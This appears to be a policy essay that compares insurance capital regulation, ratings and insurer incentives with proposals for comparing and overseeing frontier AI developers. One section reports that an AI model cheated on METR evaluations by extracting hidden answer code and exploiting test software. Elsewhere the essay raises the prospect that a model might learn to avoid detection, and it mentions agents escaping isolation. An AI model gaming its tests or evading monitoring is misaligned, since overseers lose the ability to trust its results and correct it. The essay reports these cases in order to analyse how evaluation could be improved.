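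EIOPA traced many of the lowest figures to models that measure losses from zero instead of from the expected result. Suppose an insurer expects to earn €30 million on the policies it will sell next year, but would lose €70 million on them in a 1-in-200 year. A model that measures from the expected result gives a charge of €100 million, the difference between the two outcomes. A model that measures from zero counts the expected profit as protection and gives a charge of €70 million. If the insurer had own funds of €150 million and no other risks, its ratio would be 150% under the first method and 214% under the second.

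Very profitable business can produce a negative charge under the second method. If the insurer still expected to make €5 million in its 1-in-200 year, the charge would be minus €5 million, and selling more of these policies would lower its total requirement. EIOPA found negative charges, and national supervisors began on-site inspections because of them. Supervisors have told the insurers with unusual results how they compare with others, and some insurers have changed their models.

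Internal models also generally gave lower charges than the standard formula for these risks, the opposite of the pattern for investments. The models may fit those insurers better. The difference may also reflect which insurers apply to use a model, since an insurer has more reason to pay for one if it expects a lower requirement.

### Banks that gained from low estimates

Banks provide more direct evidence of how estimates change when low ones are rewarded. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. So for several years, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate affected its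 capital requirement.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that such estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not. At the median default probability of 0.38%, this made the capital requirement 12.5% to 17.5% lower.

The difference alone could mean that the higher estimates were too cautious, so Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with later defaults. They calculated that required capital on these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had reflected actual default rates. The same group of banks did not systematically underestimate default rates when the estimates did not affect capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

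Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from low estimates, gave lower estimates for the same company than other banks did. The models also seem to have become less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. The error in the estimates was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Banks did not simply reduce their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system.

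The comparison within one company and one year makes it hard to blame the recession or a difference between borrowers. Behn and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce capital. Their data end in 2012, and regulators have since tightened the rules. Insurers may also behave differently from banks.

Still, the finding supports Solvency II's rule that the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) must not set the capital requirement. An AI developer faces a temptation like the banks' when its own test result decides whether it may release a model. The temptation is weaker if the developer publishes a result that doesn't trigger any action.

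Comparing insurers' models with one another, as EIOPA does, can reveal an insurer whose charge is unusually low, but not a bias that every insurer shares. Behn and colleagues could detect a shared bias because defaults are common enough to count, whereas 1-in-200 losses and AI catastrophes are too rare.

In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposure without weighting for risk. The ratio is harder to manipulate, but it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. The computing power used to train an AI model is a similarly crude measure. An auditor could check it, but two models trained with the same computing power could pose very different dangers.

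### Building a common formula from self-assessments

Some insurance supervisors have to compare firms' self-assessments (ORSAs) before they have a risk-based capital requirement, which is the nearest case in insurance to AI today. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) wrote its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026) mainly for supervisors in emerging and developing economies. The note explains how they can require ORSAs first and use them to design the capital requirement later.

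ORSAs are difficult to compare because each follows its insurer's own business, methods and choice of scenarios. According to the IAIS, the reports are long and complex, and without templates they can be inconsistent. It suggests that supervisors group insurers of similar size and type. Supervisors can then compare which risks the insurers rank highest, which stress tests they run and whether the tests match those risks.

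The note includes two invented insurers that show why a single ratio may not be enough.

| | Life insurer | Non-life insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency ratio | 145% | 180% |
| Insurer's own target | 160% | 150% |
| Ratio after its stress test | 120% | 90% |

The non-life insurer has the higher ratio but falls below 100% under stress. However, the life insurer tested a change in interest rates, while the non-life insurer tested a surge in claims. To judge which firm is riskier, a supervisor would need to know how severe and how likely each shock was.

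Peru dealt with part of this problem in a 2024 pilot, when its insurers prepared ORSAs for the first time. Each insurer had to calculate a baseline using the same capital model, RBC Peru, and show what would happen if interest rates rose or fell by one or two percentage points. In a separate "free" scenario, insurers could use their own models, which they did mainly for the risk that bond spreads would widen. They adjusted some of the shared model's shocks to fit their business and described business and reputational risks in words.

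The IAIS reports that the shared model made the results more consistent and comparable, and that standard templates made them much easier to analyse. It gives no measure of the improvement, so the supervisors' account is encouraging but doesn't test the method. But the design makes sense, because a reader can compare insurers on the baseline and learn from the free scenario what each one thinks the baseline misses.

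To derive a standard formula from ORSAs, a supervisor first finds the risks that most insurers name and those that would cost them most, then looks at the insurers' stress tests. Suppose eight insurers test for earthquakes, but only five use an earthquake as rare as the one the new requirement should cover. Those five expect losses of 15% to 25% of the value they insure in the affected region. The supervisor might set a shock of 20%, or 25% to be cautious. The IAIS advises leaving out tests of the wrong severity, since an insurer may run a milder one just to see the effect on profits. The supervisor can also use insurers' own targets to decide how much capital to require.

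A formula built this way could contain the insurers' mistakes. If all five used the same outdated earthquake map, the 20% would be wrong for everyone. Insurers that expected their answers to set the requirement would also have a reason to report small losses, as the German banks did. A supervisor would therefore also need outside evidence, such as geological records.

An AI regulator could follow a similar sequence. It could collect developers' risk reports, find the threats that most of them cover, and note which tests they use for each. It could then require every developer to run one baseline set of tests in the same way, and let each add its own. This would be harder than in Peru, where insurers already measured their risks in money and could all use RBC Peru. AI developers often give their conclusions in words such as "low", and nobody has a model that turns their test results into a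 shared figure for risk.

Some supervisors refuse to prescribe a template because they want the ORSA to remain the insurer's own assessment. Others provide one at first, mainly to help small insurers, and withdraw it as reports improve. The IAIS also describes a less burdensome way to help comparison, requiring each year's report to show tracked changes from the last. If Anthropic had done this in its system cards, readers could have seen at once that it had changed the meaning of "high concern" in its DNA test between July and September 2026.

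### Scores for twelve developers' policies

Outsiders have compared AI developers by scoring what their frontier safety frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. The paper gives a score, the supporting quotations and the reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

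Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each of the 65 criteria.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every leading practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
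| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

By copying one another, companies could improve most on governance, for instance by appointing an executive responsible for risk, and least on analysis, which is where a common measure of risk would have to come from. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which the criteria treat as a maximum probability and severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

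The scores compare companies' policies, not their risk. A company with weak models and a vague policy might pose much less danger than one with the best policy and the most capable models. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its models are safer than Cohere's. The scores also don't show whether a company keeps its promises, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and had to use judgment in scoring. Other assessors could weight the criteria differently and change the ranking.

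Similarly, an insurer's ORSA could include every item on a supervisor's list of required contents even if the insurer had too little capital. The supervisor would see the shortfall only in the insurer's solvency ratio.

Policy scores can still help track one company over time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured their risk partly relative to competitors. If each company relaxed its policy because the others had, none would look worse than the others, but their scores against fixed criteria would fall.

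### Three results from one test

Shared tests of AI models are a closer measure of danger than policies are, though small differences in their rules can change the results. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR uses the same set of software tasks for every model, so the results resemble solvency ratios, with one number per model on a single scale.

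In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted code that exploited the test software to learn what the hidden tests were checking. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

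| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three in six and the horizon is exactly the length of these tasks.

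Each rule can reasonably be defended. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, but counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show, though breaking into a test can itself be a dangerous skill. Discarding such attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a capable model.

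The choice also changes the ranking. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At more than 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

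A regulator could set the scoring rule, as it could tell insurers how to treat expected profits. That would stop developers from choosing the rule that suited them, but the scores of a model that cheats often and one that rarely does still wouldn't be comparable. METR thinks that cheating rates also depend on the wording of the task and the prompts, so a small change in either could alter one model's score more than another's.

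Seeing less misconduct from a model is not always a good sign either. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If a future model appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learnt to avoid detection. Two insurers with equal SCRs, by contrast, can at least agree that the one with more own funds is safer.

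### What tests, reports and audits could align

A common test protocol for AI could borrow from EIOPA's imaginary portfolios. Each developer's model would attempt the same tasks, with the same tools, time and number of attempts, and with its safeguards either on or off. The protocol would also have to specify how hard testers should try to get the best performance from a model, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look weak. Developers could submit complete records of each attempt, just as EIOPA collects detailed model outputs as well as final capital charges.

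An outside body would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their models on the answers. It would also need to be free to publish its results. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

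Even a perfect protocol would compare only what the models can do. It would leave out how many people use them, how well their safeguards work and how easily thieves could steal them. An insurer's solvency capital requirement (SCR) does include exposure, because the same storm costs an insurer with 100,000 coastal houses far more than one with 1,000.

Reporting standards could cover some of that exposure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "substantially harmonized", and together these laws create a national standard in practice. Common duties in state and European rules include risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But two companies' documents can have very different contents even when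 they share a title.

A useful standard would make companies use the same definitions and the same denominator, such as hours of agent operation. Suppose one developer reports 12 escapes from isolation in 2 million hours of running its agents, and another reports 30 in 10 million. Their rates are 6 and 3 per million hours, so the second has the better record. The standard would have to define an escape, state whether tests count, and require companies to recalculate earlier figures when a definition changes. It could not ensure that both companies looked equally hard for escapes. If the second developer noticed only one in three, its true rate would be 9 per million hours.

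Auditors could check part of that. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is the first American law to require such audits. The Act also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers will have to send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

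Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these compliance audits. Each developer writes its own framework, so if one promises to test its models every three months and another every year, both can pass. Clean audits would show that each developer had kept its word, but not that the two were equally safe. Financial auditors make companies' accounts comparable only because they check them against shared accounting rules.

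| Tool | What it could make comparable | What would still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Common test protocol | Models' performance on the same tasks | Number of users, strength of safeguards and security against theft |
| Reporting standard | Definitions of incidents and rates per hour of use | How hard each developer looks for incidents |
| Yearly compliance audit | Whether each developer followed its own policy | How demanding each policy is |

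The tools would be more useful together. Auditors could confirm that a developer had run the common tests as the protocol required, or count the days a safeguard had been off. A developer could still argue in its own report that the common tests overstated or understated its model's danger, but it would have to start from the test results and explain the difference, as an insurer must when its ORSA departs from the SCR.

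## Pressure from investors, insurers and rating agencies

Investors who can compare two insurers' solvency ratios can sell shares in the weaker one, and customers can move their business to the stronger one. Economists call this pressure market discipline. It can affect an insurer whose capital is still above its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), when the supervisor may have no grounds to intervene.

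### From a published figure to a change in the firm

Market discipline works only if the insurer publishes a figure, somebody with money at stake reads it and reacts, and the reaction gives the insurer a reason to change. After the smaller storm in the earlier example, the coastal insurer's solvency ratio fell from 167% to 92%. Its shareholders would worry, because Solvency II generally makes an insurer cancel dividends while it is below its SCR. A manufacturer that insures its factories there might wait years for payment of a large claim, so it would want an insurer that will still be solvent by then. If shareholders sold their shares and manufacturers left, the insurer would lose premiums and find it harder to raise money. Its managers could respond by buying reinsurance or selling fewer policies on the coast.

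Households have much less reason to react. They are unlikely to read a solvency report before buying a €300 policy, and in many countries a guarantee scheme would pay at least part of their claims if the insurer failed.

Large customers usually rely on rating agencies to read the accounts for them. A financial strength rating is an agency's opinion of whether an insurer will be able to pay its policyholders. The agencies use their own capital models, so a rating is a second opinion on the insurer's capital as well as a summary of it. AM Best, an American agency that specialises in insurers, calculates

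Score = (available capital − required capital) ÷ available capital × 100

It does this at several levels of severity, up to a loss expected once in 250 years. An insurer must score above 25 at that level to get the best assessment, which means more than a quarter of its capital would be left after such a loss. If AM Best put the coastal insurer's required capital at €125 million, the insurer would score 37.5 before the storm, when it had €200 million of capital, and about −14 afterwards, when it had €110 million. The agency then considers earnings, the mix of business and the quality of risk management before it sets a rating.

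Many corporate buyers will not use an insurer rated below A−. Reinsurance contracts often let the client cancel or demand security if the reinsurer's rating falls below a set level. An insurer can therefore lose business after a downgrade even if none of its customers has read its accounts.

### Evidence that customers react

*Market Discipline in Property/Casualty Insurance* (Epermanis and Harrington, 2006) examines how American insurers' premiums grew around changes in their AM Best ratings. Downgraded insurers had abnormally low premium growth in the year of the downgrade and the year after. The shortfall was larger for insurers that already had low ratings, and especially large for those that dropped below A−.

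A fall in premiums could also mean that a weakened insurer chose to sell less. Epermanis and Harrington have some evidence against that explanation, because the declines were concentrated in commercial insurance. American guaranty funds protect businesses less fully than households, so businesses have more to lose if an insurer fails. An insurer that chose to shrink would have had less reason to cut mainly commercial insurance, though it might have done so if commercial policies needed more capital. They also found no sign that insurers rated A− or lower tried to recover by rapidly selling more commercial policies after a downgrade.

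It is less clear whether the yearly reports that Solvency II requires insurers to publish have a similar effect. Researchers can look for a jump in share prices on the day a report comes out, but large listed insurers usually announce their solvency ratios earlier, along with their profits, so their shares might not move that day even if investors care a great deal about the ratio. Many other insurers have no traded shares because their policyholders own them or because they belong to a larger group.

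Pressure from ratings can also be too strong. In September 2008, agencies downgraded the American insurer AIG, which entitled its trading partners to demand billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have. The next day, the US government agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The contracts had turned a gradual loss of confidence into a sudden demand for cash, so AIG had no time to reduce its risks.

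### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic became the first publicly listed frontier AI company when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price*. Alphabet, which owns Google, also builds frontier models, but its share price mostly reflects its other businesses. Anthropic's share price is therefore the first that could show how investors react to news about a frontier developer's safety.

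Anthropic warned of catastrophe in its filing, but investors still ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

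| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | $83 | Anthropic sold its shares at this price |
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | The shares opened at $111.50 and then fell back |
| 24 November | $81.90 at the close | The shares closed below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest | The shares fell to their lowest price so far |
| 30 November | About $106 at the close | Anthropic announced a delay to its next model |
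| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | The shares reached a record of $122.18 during the day |

The prices come from The National, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The 30 November close is calculated from the next day's rise.

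News reports give very different values for Anthropic, mainly because they count different numbers of shares. At the first day's close, the company was worth about $1.27 trillion counting only existing shares. Its fully diluted value, which also counts shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees, was $1.75 trillion. By 3 December the first figure had risen to about $1.6 trillion, which implies a fully diluted value of almost $2.2 trillion.

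Reports also differ on how much the sale raised. The National reports $81.3 billion, the price of 980 million shares, while CNA and UA.News report $93.5 billion. The larger figure is almost exactly 15% higher, so it probably includes the extra shares that underwriters, the banks that sell a new issue, usually have an option to buy.

CNA's reasons for the slump in November included unease about the returns on AI spending, a brief leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia, and share sales worth more than $280 million each by Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. None of its reasons concerned harm to the public. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the interviewer did ask what models that go rogue would mean for investors. An analyst in the same interview wanted the filing to show how much computing capacity Anthropic had contracted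 for 2027 and 2028, and what would happen to its finances if that capacity arrived late.

### A safety delay and a rising share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, the day the company announced a six-week delay in training to improve safety (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of the exchange's shares, gained 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

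It would be easy to conclude that investors rewarded caution. Economists would test that with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return it would normally have had on a day when the market moved by the same amount. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return was

15.86% − 1.45% ≈ 14.4%

The company was worth about $1.2 trillion before that day, so the abnormal return added about $170 billion to its value. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in less than $8 billion of revenue in six weeks. Even if investors thought the delay was an excellent decision, it is hard to see how it could be worth $170 billion.

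Other news better explains most of the rise. The investment bank Baird published its first assessment of Anthropic on the same day and predicted a share price of $125. The shares had already risen 11% on the previous trading day. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but investors who believed them might have expected the company to be more valuable as well as more dangerous.

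One day could not settle the question in any case. If the shares typically move 9% a day and safety announcements raise or lower them by 3%, researchers would need about

(2 × 9 ÷ 3)² = 36

such announcements to distinguish the effect from ordinary movements with reasonable confidence. The incidents of the summer cannot help. Anthropic was not yet listed when it disclosed its models' break-ins, and OpenAI was still private in November.

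Amodei described the delays in launching models as "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If shareholders come to agree, they may press the company to release models sooner. They would have little direct power to insist, because one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains. Shareholders who thought the founders were being reckless would have just as little power to stop them. Investors can still put pressure on the founders by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares.

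### Why lenders looked at computing bills

Lenders care about a narrower question than shareholders do. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. If lenders would recover only part of their money after a default, their expected loss each year is

Expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost

Kroll, a smaller agency than Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade, the range that agencies consider relatively safe. The rating became public in the autumn, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it, according to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026). It applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid after other debt, in a $35 billion deal to finance chips. Broadcom guaranteed the rest.

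The junior debt paid about 8.5% a year and the senior debt 5.75%. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, and the whole gap of 2.75 percentage points compensated them for that risk, they put the yearly chance of default at about 4.6%. Their actual estimate was probably lower, because lenders also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that Anthropic's models contribute to a pandemic and the resulting claims bankrupt the company. By the same calculation, that adds 0.06 percentage points to the lenders' expected loss, which is hard to notice in a gap of 2.75 points. A 1% chance would add 0.6 points, which would give lenders a good reason to react. But they would react in the same way whether the catastrophe cost $200 billion or $16 trillion, since either would bankrupt the company. They would not react at all if they expected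 courts to find the company not liable.

An insurer's financial strength rating measures its ability to pay policyholders, who are most of the people harmed when an insurer fails. An AI catastrophe, however, would mainly hurt people who had never lent to the developer or bought anything from it.

Bond investors' concerns about Anthropic were therefore financial. In late November, fund managers expected the three large agencies to rate it BB or BB+, mainly because of its roughly $900 billion of commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). They also worried about its profitability and lack of other businesses, NDTV Profit reports. The investment firm Blackstone had earlier expected an investment-grade rating, but by the end of October it was telling investors the rating could be lower, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026),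 a summary of a Financial Times report. Hindustan Times also reports that junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals had by then traded at yields above 10%.

Even a company's financial performance can be hard to measure. NDTV Profit calls Anthropic loss-making, but thezvi considers it profitable. Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72 billion came from accounting charges. These arose because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss. Kroll also had to rate the company without seeing its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. 许 reports that Kroll used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

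Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which advised Anthropic and OpenAI on their flotations, lobbied the large rating agencies for investment-grade ratings, according to a Financial Times report cited in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. GlobalCapital compares this with the years before 2008, when agencies gave high ratings to securities based on poor mortgages. Companies usually pay for their own ratings, which gives agencies a reason to please them. An AI safety rating would have the same weakness if developers chose and paid the firm that issued it.

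### Money that depends on a letter grade

A credit rating matters to Anthropic because contracts and laws attach costs to it. The company can borrow up to $15 billion from a group of banks under an agreement it made in September. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that it would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A rating, and 1.25 points with BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference would be

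0.5% × $15 billion = $75 million a year

The banks would also give up their guarantees and security if at least two of the three large agencies rated the company investment grade.

Other lenders must respond to ratings, either by law or under their own rules. Pension funds and insurers often cannot buy bonds below investment grade. According to NDTV Profit, investment-grade companies can borrow in a market of $8.6 trillion, and lower-rated companies in one of $1.7 trillion. A lower rating on a bond can also raise a European insurer's SCR. Under the standard formula in force in 2026, a five-year bond rated BBB carries a charge of 12.5% of its value, and one rated BB 22.5%. An insurer that bought €100 million of Anthropic's five-year bonds would therefore face a charge of €22.5 million if they were rated BB, instead of €12.5 million at BBB, before diversification.

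The banks' agreement could have used a different measure. Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on environmental targets, such as cutting emissions. A developer could similarly agree to pay more if, for example, an auditor found that its agents escaped isolation more often than in the previous year. But a lender would earn more interest when the record got worse, so it would have no reason to press for improvement or to question the auditor. The developer's incentive to improve would also be small. A surcharge of half a percentage point on the whole $15 billion would cost Anthropic $75 million a year, about what it earned in ten hours in the third quarter.

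### Insurers that exclude AI

Liability insurers have more reason than lenders to care about safety, because they may have to pay the victims, but many are moving to exclude AI claims from their policies. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 US states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law. These policies cover ordinary businesses against claims such as customer injuries, so most of the exclusions concern companies that use AI, not those that build it.

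The scope of an AI exclusion depends on its wording. Some exclusions apply only to claims for a particular loss, while others apply to any claim arising out of what an AI system produced. Suppose a hotel uses AI to plan its cleaning, the plan misses a corridor, and a guest slips on a wet floor. Under the broader wording, an insurer could argue that the injury claim arose out of the AI's plan and is therefore excluded. Some exclusions also extend to "similar automated decision-making systems", which could include ordinary software.

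AI-specific policies also have gaps. Some cover only a model the customer has named in advance, used for its stated purpose, so a company that switches to a new version could lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That could exclude the most capable models, since Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

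An insurer with an effective exclusion no longer loses money if AI becomes more dangerous, so it has no reason to follow measures of AI risk or ask customers for safeguards. The hotel now bears the loss and has more reason to choose its AI supplier carefully, but it has far less expertise than an insurer and cannot inspect the developer. Insurers that still offer cover could provide both expertise and inspection. They could charge lower premiums to customers with better controls, or refuse cover until an auditor confirmed that an agent could not make payments without a person's approval.

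### When insurance reduces risk

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that comes with insurance. His baseline is how careful a company would be without insurance, given liability, competition and its own biases. He says insurance has a net regulatory effect if it brings the company closer to the level of care that is best for society.

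Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, basing each customer's premium on their risk, monitoring the customer, requiring certain safety practices, and refusing claims if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

In the earlier example, a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and a safeguard would halve its 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the developer in an average year, for a $20 billion disaster and a $2 trillion one. The insurance policy pays up to $50 billion, and the developer is liable for all the harm.

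| Insurance | $20 billion disaster | $2 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $500 million |
| $50 billion policy with a fixed premium | Nothing | $500 million |
| $50 billion policy with a premium that follows the risk | $100 million | $750 million |

For the smaller disaster, insurance with a fixed premium removes the financial reason to buy the safeguard, and a well-priced premium only restores it. For the larger disaster, the developer loses its whole $100 billion with or without the policy, so insurance creates no moral hazard, and a premium that varies with the risk adds $250 million a year to the incentive to buy the safeguard.

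This fits Trout's conclusion that insurance can reduce risk most for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. A company already has reasons to avoid small accidents and faulty products, since its customers can go elsewhere. But $750 million a year is far below the $10 billion that the same safeguard would save society. The effect is limited because the insurer's loss is capped, so a $50 billion policy costs it the same whether the harm is $200 billion or $2 trillion.

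The table also shows why a developer may not want such a policy. The developer would pay about $500 million a year in premiums, but in the $2 trillion disaster the entire $50 billion would go to victims and the developer would still lose everything. Trout therefore thinks lawmakers would have to make catastrophe insurance compulsory.

Besides the race for customers, Trout gives other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. Safety research costs money up front and helps competitors that did not pay for it. An accident at one developer could damage the reputation of them all. Founders of young companies are often overconfident. He also mentions the winner's curse, meaning that when several companies judge the same danger, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that underestimated it most. An insurer that worked with every developer could correct some of these problems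 by paying for shared research and comparing the developers' judgments of danger.

Trout's preferred policy would apply only to a few major developers and only to catastrophic risks that ordinary insurance excludes. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would also ban pure captives, insurers that belong to the one company they insure. A developer that met the rule through a captive would in effect be insuring itself, as OpenAI has considered doing, and no outsider would have a stake in its safety. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low limits would be worse.

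### Objections to relying on insurers

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from more AI insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He also reports sceptics' evidence that insurers in some industries have failed to limit moral hazard or to coordinate with one another. Some have underpriced risk to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to fill in checklists or hide information to avoid liability.

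If one insurer covered all developers, it would not need to cut its prices to beat competitors, which answers one of these objections. But a mistake in its model would affect every developer. If the developers owned the insurer, they might prefer that it ask few questions, though they would also have some reason to want strict rules for one another, because each would help pay for the others' disasters.

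No one can price the risk well, either. If the true chance of the $2 trillion disaster is 1% but the insurer believes it is 0.1%, adding the safeguard lowers the developer's premium by only $25 million a year, instead of $250 million. The insurer could still help by requiring safeguards as a condition of cover, if it judged correctly which ones reduce the danger.

An insurer might make coverage conditional on the developer running classifiers against biological weapons at all times. If the developer left them off for months, as Anthropic did for its contractors, and a catastrophe followed, the insurer could refuse to pay. That threat might make the developer more careful, but a refusal would deprive the victims of the money that the policy was supposed to provide. Lawmakers could require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer, but the insurer could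 recover only what the developer had left.

Trout also considers the objection that insurance could crowd out regulation. Lawmakers might decide that insurers were dealing with the danger and put off safety rules, even though insurers have no reason to prevent harm beyond their policy limits.

American nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, inspects plants and gives each a confidential grade. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants against damage, considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs the operator money, even though the grade is not itself a sum of money or a probability. This is easier to arrange when the insurer covers the plant itself, because the insurer knows roughly what the plant is worth and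 the operator wants the cover. An AI developer has no comparable asset that its models are likely to destroy.

### Who would lose money if an AI safety measure got worse

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the stockbroker Webull reported this to its customers, who could not yet buy or sell Anthropic's shares. Investors now can, but a further rise to "moderate" would reduce the share price only if they expected it to cause lost sales, lawsuits or delays. It would not automatically change Anthropic's bank loan or credit rating.

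Customers could supply some of the missing pressure through their purchasing rules. If customers who provide 5% of Anthropic's revenue left, the company would lose about $850 million a quarter, much more than the $75 million a year at stake in its credit agreement. Many customers can leave with little notice. A hospital, for example, could buy only from developers whose auditors confirm that certain safeguards are running. But a hospital has most reason to worry about wrong answers in its own wards, and very little reason to refuse a good model because a stranger might use it to make a pathogen.

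Governments have a stronger reason to care about that stranger, since they would have to deal with the pandemic. A government could suspend purchases from a developer whose safeguards had failed for more than a set time, even without knowing how likely the failure was to cause a catastrophe. It would have to be willing to lose access to the best models, which would be hard if its military or intelligence agencies depended on them. Several governments acting together would have more influence than one.

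A law could affect every developer, including those that sell little to governments. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has proposed letting regulators block training, internal use or release when they judge the risks unacceptable. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training or using a new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models.

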